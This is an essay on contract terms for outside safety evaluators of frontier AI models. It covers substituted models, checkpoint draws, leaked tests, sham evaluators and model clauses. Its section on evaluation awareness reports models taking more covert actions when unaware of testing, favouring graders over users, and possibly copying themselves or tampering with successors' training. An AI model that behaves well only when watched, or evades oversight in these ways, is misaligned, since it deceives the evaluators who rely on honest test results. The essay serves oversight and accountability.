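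The referee could also suggest a compromise before ruling. D Young & Co reports that a European patent court in Mannheim issued its own settlement proposal in the dispute between Samsung and ZTE. A referee might propose that the developer run a disputed test itself while the evaluator watches. If the developer ignored a ruling, the referee could make it pay the evaluator's staff costs for each day lost and publish a short notice of the breach. The payment would be trivial for a large developer, but the notice could matter a lot if a regulator or customer was relying on the evaluation.

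## Preventing gaming of the tests and of the access rules

A developer can meet every deadline in the contract, obey the referee and still leave an evaluator with a misleading result. It might supply a better-behaved model than the one customers use, or train the model on the evaluator's questions. The model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. Evaluators can cheat too, if they want access for a purpose other than evaluation.

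### Substituted models and final versions

In April 2025, Meta had a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the released model, which gave shorter and plainer answers. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

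The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The written confirmation makes substitution riskier for the developer, but Arena still has to detect the substitution.

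A safety evaluator could use a cryptographic hash as a model fingerprint to detect whether the developer has released a different model from the one it supplied for testing. The hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file changes the string. The developer would record the hash of the weights it supplies for testing. After release, an independent expert would hash the weights on the servers that handle customers' requests. If the two strings match, the weights are the same.

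The rest of the product could still differ, for example if the developer uses strict classifiers in testing and loose ones in the product it sells. A mismatch can also arise without any intent to deceive, because developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes its weights. The developer should therefore also register the compressed version, the model's standing instructions and its classifier settings.

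An evaluator can also compare the test version's behaviour with the public model's. Suppose the test version refused 480 of 500 harmful requests. After release, the evaluator sends the same 500 requests through an ordinary customer account that the developer cannot link to the evaluator. The contract should allow this. If the public model refuses only 400, the developer has to explain the difference.

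Testing only the final version of a model can mislead an evaluator even when the model is genuine. Apollo Research argues that such testing comes too late to catch incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, a misaligned model could already have run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar point by contrasting AI models with cars and toys, which are suited to testing before sale because they mainly endanger their buyers.

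Earlier checkpoints may also reveal something that later training hides. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues its own goals. The final version will escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. Halfway through training, it may still misbehave clumsily or reason in a way that people can follow. Apollo is very uncertain whether this will happen, and it has an interest in the argument because it hopes to carry out such assessments itself. But the burden on developers is fairly small, because evaluators can study checkpoints while training continues, without delaying the launch. The idea is also workable, since OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.

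A developer that chooses which checkpoints are tested can leave out the bad ones, so the contract should provide for a random draw. Suppose training produces 60 checkpoints and a worrying behaviour appears in only six consecutive ones. Ten checkpoints drawn at random have a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. Dividing the 60 into ten consecutive groups of six and drawing one from each group raises the chance to at least 75%. Testing every sixth checkpoint would always include one, but during a live run the developer could predict which checkpoints would be tested and remove the behaviour from them. The developer should record each checkpoint's hash when it saves the file, before the draw, so that it cannot alter a checkpoint afterwards without detection.

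### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It becomes a problem when the model behaves differently as a result, even if the developer did not intend it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave 12 models 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

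These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. A model working on a task may never consider the question, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, provided the models answered honestly. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones.

There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate at which the model took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of this model would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

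Training may make the problem worse. Apollo Research reports from its work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Detecting when a grader is present would help such a model satisfy those preferences.

Apollo argues that evaluators need white-box access because without it they cannot detect or correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. According to Apollo, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. An evaluator with only the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to the model's activations by default whenever they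 can reasonably suspect awareness or sandbagging.

Apollo also asks for the tools that developers use themselves. Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in two of its models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo argues that if a developer's own team can do this, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool unless the developer shows that the evaluators do not need it. This requirement would be close to the equivalence of inputs that BT accepted for its phone lines.

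The argument for white-box access is strongest for tests of deception and sabotage, because a dangerous model would have the most reason to behave well during them. But suppressing the model's awareness of being tested may disturb other signals, so the intervention itself could cause some of the extra misbehaviour. An evaluator can check this by suppressing an unrelated signal equally strongly and comparing the results. If suppressing awareness raises misbehaviour by ten percentage points and suppressing the unrelated signal raises it by nine, awareness explains little of the increase.

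Evaluators who have only black-box access can at least measure how obvious their tests are. They could run the method of Li and colleagues on a draft test, rewrite the parts that models easily recognise as a test, and publish the final detection score beside the safety result. Readers could then give less weight to good behaviour on a test that the model could detect nine times in ten.

A developer could also make a model's awareness of being tested harder to detect by changing how the model reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that competition may push developers towards designs without human-readable reasoning. A contract that promises evaluators "the chain of thought" would then give them no readable reasoning, so it should require the developer to replace any evidence that disappears, for instance by adding access to activations.

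### Leaked tests and private trial runs

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can pass without having the quality the test is supposed to measure. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators therefore need some privacy from the developer. The AI Security Institute reports that its Canadian counterpart advises evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data, partly to keep models from being trained on it.

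An evaluator can detect a leak by writing 400 questions of similar difficulty, publishing a random 200 and holding back the rest. If a model gets 90% of the published questions right and 70% of the held-back ones, it has probably learned from the published ones. But the held-back questions stay secret only if the developer cannot read them in its logs, which is another reason for an independent custodian. The evaluator should also retire questions after using them.

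A test can influence training even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer sees worrying reasoning in a test, trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning, tests again, and repeats this ten times. The model may have become safer, or the developer may have trained it to hide the signs. Apollo proposes that developers record what they saw and what they changed each time, and share the record with an outside reviewer. Nobody yet knows how much of this adjustment is acceptable, but an evaluator should at least know how many attempts it took to get a clean result.

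Private trial runs cause a related problem, because a developer can test many versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none.

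Access to users' prompts was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much private testing could help. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Two of the paper's simulated results are also hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from testing 20.

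Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It added that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test privately.

Arena is right about the margin of error, but choosing the highest score exploits that error. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical copies will on average score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. New votes correct this on a live leaderboard, but a safety report has no such correction because the evaluator usually finishes the test once and publishes.

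Arena now states that all providers may test several versions. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and publishes a list of retired models. But providers can still test versions privately and withdraw them, and the 2026 policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and setting a limit, such as three versions at a time.

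A small lead on a leaderboard is often weak evidence that one model is better than another. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 claims on a different leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. The data did not support 391 of them, even before accounting for private trials.

Selective publication of safety tests could hide a serious flaw. Suppose each evaluation has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. A developer that commissions five independent evaluations then has a 67% chance of receiving at least one clean report, and could publish only that one. Medical research had a similar problem, and since 2005 leading journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

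A developer could register each outside evaluation before it starts, naming the evaluator, the question and the model's hash. It would later publish the conclusion or state that the evaluation ended without one. The register should leave out the developer's internal tests, because having to publish every early failure might discourage the developer from looking for problems.

### Sham evaluators

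A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to train a much smaller model, Alpaca, which followed simple instructions much as the original did. Copying a frontier model's harder skills would take far more data, but an evaluator may legitimately need 100,000 requests or more.

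Raw chains of thought are especially useful to someone trying to copy a model because they show how it reaches its answers. Apollo calls such material "diffuse", meaning that it is valuable only in bulk, and proposes limiting how fast it can leave the developer's machines, as with the weights. The evaluator could still export its scores and a few hundred examples, which would be of little use to a sham evaluator. The limit would make honest evaluators' work somewhat less convenient.

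Some impostors may want a helpful-only model to help them carry out an attack. A single answer could be enough, so the developer would have to rely on isolation and the custodian's scans instead of a limit on volume.

Vetting will catch some impostors, but a rival could hire respectable researchers and hide its ownership behind a new nonprofit. The custodian can therefore also check an evaluator's activity against the test plan it submitted. For example, an organisation that says it is testing refusals has no obvious use for 80,000 worked solutions to programming problems. For training data, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run or a narrow slice from a current one. This would let a new evaluator build a track record before it sees anything that a rival would pay much for.

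A developer could also falsely accuse a critic of being a sham evaluator. An evaluator may make unusual requests because it is following up an unexpected finding. The custodian should first ask for an explanation, and the referee should decide whether to end access. If the only risk is that someone is copying the model, slowing data exports would protect the developer in the meantime without stopping the evaluation.

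### Keeping terms equal while tests vary

FRAND terms work best when they are public, but publishing them also lets a developer see what to prepare for. Volkswagen exploited similar predictability in its diesel cars. Regulators tested emissions in laboratories on a standard driving cycle, and the company's software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. In 2015, American regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU has since added tests on ordinary roads, where the rules are public but the route, traffic and weather vary.

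An access contract can separate rules from tests in the same way. The developer and evaluator would agree on everything in the left-hand column below and publish it. The developer would learn what is in the right-hand column only when it had to act on it, and would never see some of the questions.

| Published and equal for comparable evaluators | Unpredictable for the developer |
|---|---|
| Access level, number of requests and working days | Test questions and scenarios |
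| Number of checkpoints and the method of drawing them | Which checkpoints the draw selects |
| Number of unannounced assessments a year | Their dates |
| Events that trigger an extra assessment | Which systems the evaluator examines first |
| The list of qualified evaluators and the rotation rule | Who receives the next assignment |

Random draws may give one evaluator a revealing checkpoint and another an uninformative one, but that is not discrimination if both had the same chance. Some developers may complain that they faced harder questions than others. The evaluator can reduce this problem by drawing each test from a common pool of questions that it has sorted by difficulty.

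A developer also needs protection against an evaluator that changes its questions after seeing the answers. Before testing starts, the evaluator can give the developer a hash of its question file. The hash does not reveal the questions, but the referee can later hash the file again to check that it has not changed. The evaluator can still add questions to follow up a surprising result, as long as its report identifies them as additions.

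Charnock and colleagues distinguish between assessments that are held at the developer's discretion, periodic, triggered by an event, or unannounced. They prefer continuous assessment, with periodic reviews as an interim measure. Continuous access makes unannounced assessments easier because embedded evaluators have already passed the security checks. An outside team that needs two weeks of approvals cannot arrive unannounced, which is another reason to approve evaluators' security once a year in advance.

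The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests retesting when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, when a system changes significantly, or when outside developments affect what it can do. If the contract states a threshold for "significant", a developer could split one large update into several small ones that each stay below it to avoid retesting. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined changes since the last assessment.

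### Rotation and lenient evaluators

Secret questions become easier to predict if the same people write them every year. A developer that has seen three of an evaluator's reports can guess what the evaluator will test next, even without training on the old questions. Overlapping three-year terms would also help by regularly bringing in a new approach. The outgoing evaluator should give its successor its list of unresolved problems but not its unused questions, since the successor should write its own.

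Rotation also lets the developer look for a more lenient evaluator, a practice known in accounting as opinion shopping. A listed American company that changes its auditor must disclose certain earlier consultations with the new one, including advice on what opinion it might give. An access contract could go further and forbid a developer from asking candidates what they expect to conclude. To take the choice away from the developer, an independent trustee could draw lots among the qualified evaluators. The register should record any objection the developer makes to the result.

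Drawing lots does not help if most of the qualified evaluators are lenient. An accrediting body could test for this by planting ten faults in an older model and giving it to every evaluator. An evaluator that finds two faults when most find seven or eight should lose its place on the list until it improves. The body would have to plant different faults each year because evaluators, like developers, can prepare for a predictable test.

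## A worked case: one developer and three applicants

In this invented case, a developer plans to release a model in eight weeks. Customers will be able to fine-tune the model, and the developer claims that its safeguards will still work after fine-tuning. Three organisations ask to test the claim, and each wants fine-tuning access and a helpful-only version. The first is a nonprofit that has tested the developer's models for three years. The second is a university group whose report on an earlier model led a large customer to leave the developer. The third is a consultancy that is 30% owned by a rival developer. The developer has enough engineers and isolated test environments for only two evaluators.

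### Whether anyone can demand access

The developer has signed the EU code of practice, and its revenue is high enough for California's SB 53 to apply. In its published safety framework, it promises that at least two qualified outside evaluators will test each major model before release, on FRAND terms. No real developer is known to have promised FRAND terms.

The framework settles the first decision, because California's attorney general can enforce it. The developer must admit two evaluators, but none of the three applicants can insist on being one of them. Only the consultancy could try a competition claim, because it is linked to a rival, and it would have to show that the refusal harmed competition.

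A developer acting in bad faith would have written a vaguer framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This reasonably describes good practice, and the Forum does not present it as a standard. But if a developer promised nothing more in its framework, it could decide that no outside test would be meaningful this time, and the attorney general would struggle to show a breach.

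### Who gets the two places

The developer published its eligibility rules months before anyone applied. They cover competence, recent ties to the developer, control by a rival, and proven breaches of confidentiality.

The nonprofit qualifies. One of its researchers left the developer eight months ago, so that person may help with the experiments but may not sign the conclusions.

The university group also qualifies. It has published two evaluations of fine-tuned models, including the damaging report. It did that work through an ordinary customer account, so it disclosed nothing confidential. The developer says the report exaggerated the problem. Serious errors could count against the group's competence, but only if the developer checks the nonprofit's reports just as closely.

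The consultancy fails because the rival has a seat on its board. It could still comply with AEF-1, because of the gap on rivals that Bak-Coleman identified. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but that test would not exclude the consultancy either, because it holds none. A developer therefore needs a separate rule about rivals. If the rival had only a 10% stake, with no board seat or veto, all three applicants would qualify and an independent person would draw lots for the two places.

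A developer acting in bad faith might prefer the consultancy to the university group, because the consultancy would fill the second place and the developer could dismiss any bad finding as a rival's propaganda. After seeing who had applied, the developer could drop the rule about rivals and require "a constructive working relationship". The dates on the rules and the applications would show that the rules changed after the applications arrived.

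### What the evaluators can use

The claim being tested determines what access the evaluators need. To check whether the safeguards survive, they need unfiltered fine-tuning and the helpful-only version, and AL2 access covers both. OpenAI has given similar access to outside organisations, which tested its models for cybersecurity and biological risks with and without safeguards.

A developer that wanted to avoid the test could offer a methodology review instead, in which outsiders read the developer's own results and suggest improvements. OpenAI chose this for its open-weight model gpt-oss, saying that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. That reason would not apply here, because the developer is about to sell fine-tuning as a service. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors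 that appear only during testing.

### Security conditions

For the helpful-only version, the developer requires named users, physical security keys and an isolated environment on its servers. Its own testers work under the same conditions. The nonprofit also has a written policy like METR's, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The university group has no security manager, but it can meet all three conditions by buying a few keys because the model never leaves the developer's servers.

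The developer also wants the university group to work at its offices, a four-hour flight away. Its own testers use the same environment from home, so it has to drop this condition unless it can name a specific risk that justifies the difference.

Staff approval is easier to abuse. According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen the evaluator's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a hostile developer could admit the university group and then reject the lead author of the damaging report over "confidentiality". The developer should have to show that the author disclosed a secret, which did not happen in this case.

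### Charge and equal treatment

Under the developer's price list, nonprofits and universities get the scheduled access free. The university group wants 500,000 extra requests and pays the developer's computing cost of $15,000. The nonprofit would pay the same rate for extra requests.

A developer could discriminate without changing its list prices. It could give the nonprofit $100,000 of free credits as a "research grant" and charge the university group $40,000 for "security set-up". Anyone judging the terms should therefore compare everything each evaluator pays and receives.

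The two evaluators are similarly situated because they are testing the same claim with the same security. They should get the same model versions, working days and publication rights. The nonprofit will also interview staff, because it is checking whether the safety team can block a release. The university group did not propose to check that, so this difference follows from the task. But the developer wants the nonprofit to publish on release day and the university group to wait another 60 days because of the group's earlier report. A past finding does not justify worse terms, so the developer must offer both the same date.

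A developer acting in bad faith could also sign identical contracts, then answer the nonprofit within an hour and make the university group wait two days for each reply. Equal treatment therefore has to cover speed of service as well as the written terms.

### Fitting the work into eight weeks

Eight weeks contain 40 business days, and the work takes all of them.

| Business days | Step |
|---|---|
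| 1–5 | The developer checks eligibility and sends complete written offers; an independent firm starts checking the evaluators' security |
| 6–10 | The evaluators accept or make counter-offers; the firm finishes |
| 11–12 | The developer opens the accounts, and each evaluator runs a test request |
| 13–28 | The evaluators test the latest checkpoint |
| 29–32 | They repeat their most important tests on the final version |
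| 33–35 | Each writes a two-page summary |
| 36–40 | The developer checks the summaries for secrets, and its board reads them before approving the release |

The usual ten days for redaction do not fit before the release, so the developer gets five days to redact the summary and ten to redact the full report, which appears after the release. The evaluators send the unredacted summaries directly to the board. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter similarly asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with companies' boards.

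The timetable also requires the developer to stop changing the model by day 28. If the developer changes the model after day 32, the hash will no longer match, and the evaluators' results will apply to a version that nobody will use.

Because the schedule has no spare days, a developer can ruin the evaluation while appearing cooperative. It could open the accounts a week late and apologise, or bring the release forward by a week to match a competitor's launch. Either may be innocent, so the contract should attach the same consequence to both regardless of motive, as the timing clause below does.

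### When the results differ

The university group trains the model on 200 harmful examples, and the model then answers 410 of 500 harmful requests. The nonprofit uses 200 different examples, and its version answers only 90. The developer asks the university group to remove both the examples and the number 200 from its report, because they could help criminals.

The referee lets the developer remove the examples because a reader could use them to repeat the attack. The number has to stay, since it mainly shows how little effort the attack takes. The two evaluators then compare their methods and find that the university group's examples covered more kinds of request. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ, and in this case the explanation is more useful than either result alone.

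A developer acting in bad faith would advertise the 90 and ignore the 410. It might also sue the university group for breach of confidence, since even a weak claim could frighten the university's lawyers into withdrawing the report. The letter asks for reasonable protection against such lawsuits, and its ban on retaliation also protects an evaluator's choice of reasonable methods.

### Six model clauses

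A lawyer would have to adapt these clauses to the law that governs the contract. Schedule 1 lists the claims to test, Schedule 2 describes the access and identifies the model by its hash, and Schedule 3 names the referee.

> *Scope.* The Developer must give the Evaluator enough access to test each claim in Schedule 1. The parties presume that the access in Schedule 2 is enough. If Schedule 2 does not allow a test that the Evaluator describes for a listed claim, the Developer must, within five business days, provide the missing access or another way to obtain equally good evidence.

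A hostile developer would make the claims in Schedule 1 too vague to test or too narrow to matter. "The safeguards are robust" gives an evaluator nothing to measure, and "the safeguards resist the examples in our own test set" could be true of a dangerous model. The evaluator should not sign until each claim names an attacker, a budget and a failure rate.

> *Timing.* The evaluation lasts 20 business days, starting the day after the Evaluator successfully runs the agreed test request. Each day on which the Evaluator can use less than 90% of its scheduled access extends the evaluation by one day. If the Developer releases the Model before the evaluation ends, it must publish the Evaluator's list of unmet requests on the day of release, and must not describe the Model as independently evaluated until the evaluation ends.

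The contract should define "release" as giving any customer access to the model. Otherwise, a developer could give the model to a million customers as a "limited preview" and say that it had not released it yet. For a model that the developer keeps for its own use, the contract should count the first day of general use by staff as the release date.

> *Charge.* The Developer must provide the access in Schedule 2 free of charge to nonprofit and university evaluators. For further access, it may charge only the extra cost that the Evaluator's request causes, and it must itemise that cost. No charge, credit or payment may depend on the Evaluator's findings.

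The last sentence follows OpenAI's policy on payments and the Forum's letter. But the developer still decides how much work a request needs, so it could assign three engineers for two weeks to a job that one of them could do in an afternoon. A written quote before the work starts, with a right to have an independent accountant check it, would make it harder to inflate the bill.

> *Equal treatment.* The Developer must not give the Evaluator worse terms or slower service than another evaluator with a similar task and similar security, unless the task or a specific security risk justifies the difference. The Developer must show its compliance within five business days of a reasoned request. An independent lawyer may read any confidential contract and report the result.

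Little existing wording can be reused for this clause. The protocols that OpenAI published in November have six headings, from scoping to publication, and none is about equal treatment. The clause's main weakness is that it lasts only as long as the contract. A developer could treat the university group fairly for eight weeks and never invite it back. Fixed appointments of several years reduce this problem, but the developer still chooses the first appointee unless a trustee does so or the selection is made by lottery.

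> *Redaction.* Despite any other term, the Evaluator controls its report. Within ten business days of receiving a draft, or five for a summary of up to two pages, the Developer may ask the Evaluator to remove customers' data, unfixed security flaws, dangerous instructions or trade secrets. The Developer must propose the smallest change that protects the information, and may not object to a passage for being unfavourable. If the Developer misses the deadline, the Evaluator may publish. The Evaluator may mark each removal, give the reason for it and explain how it affects the conclusions.

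The redaction clause begins with those words because a developer can otherwise use the contract's definitions to undo it. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 counts the evaluator's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. Another ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then.

Trade secrets remain the weak point, because the developer knows better than anyone what would help a rival. Marking redactions helps readers, but it can also cause a dispute. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they protected. The referee may therefore have to approve the description of a redaction as well as the redaction itself.

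> *Disputes.* Either party may send a dispute to the Referee named in Schedule 3, whose decisions bind both. The Referee must decide disputes about access within two business days and disputes about redaction within five. The Developer pays the Referee's fees unless the Evaluator has manifestly acted in bad faith. The Developer must not reduce access, end the evaluation or sue the Evaluator because of its reasonable methods or its findings.

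If the named referee resigns in the third week and both sides must agree on a successor, a developer that wants to avoid having a referee can reject every candidate until the model is released. Schedule 3 should name a reserve and let an arbitration institution fill any later vacancy. Referees may also favour the side likely to hire them again, so each should serve a single fixed term.

### A checklist for real terms

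Each question below can be answered from a document, such as the contract, the developer's published framework or a log of requests. The last column gives the answers for the terms that Transluce has published for its pilot at OpenAI. "Unanswered" means that the published terms do not address the point, though the full contract might. Other agreements cover some of these points. For example, the Apollo terms that Mowshowitz quotes protect unfavourable findings. An answer may also be a reason for concern, as with the question about who decides disputes.

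| Question | Transluce's published terms |
|---|---|
| Does an enforceable document require the developer to admit outside evaluators? | **Unanswered** |
| Did the developer publish its eligibility rules before it chose? | **Unanswered** |
| Do the terms name the claims and the exact model versions to test? | Partly: they name the subject, but refer only to "a handful" of models |
| Do they list every form of access, including fine-tuning and helpful-only versions? | Partly: they list raw chains of thought, transcripts and documents, but neither of these two |
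| Do the developer's own staff face the same security conditions for the same access? | **Unanswered** |
| Who pays for computing, and does the evaluator receive a fee? | OpenAI pays for computing; Transluce takes no fee |
| Must the developer explain why another evaluator has better terms? | **Unanswered** |
| Does late access extend the evaluation? | **Unanswered** |
| Is there a deadline for answering requests for more access? | **Unanswered**; OpenAI decides whether to grant them |
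| Do the terms limit the grounds for redaction and set a deadline? | Partly: the grounds include any non-public information, with no stated deadline |
| May the evaluator publish refusals and explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes |
| Does someone independent of the developer decide disputes? | No: OpenAI's executives and a committee of its foundation's board hear them |
| Is there a deadline for deciding disputes? | **Unanswered** |
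| Do the terms forbid retaliation, including lawsuits, over methods or findings? | **Unanswered** |
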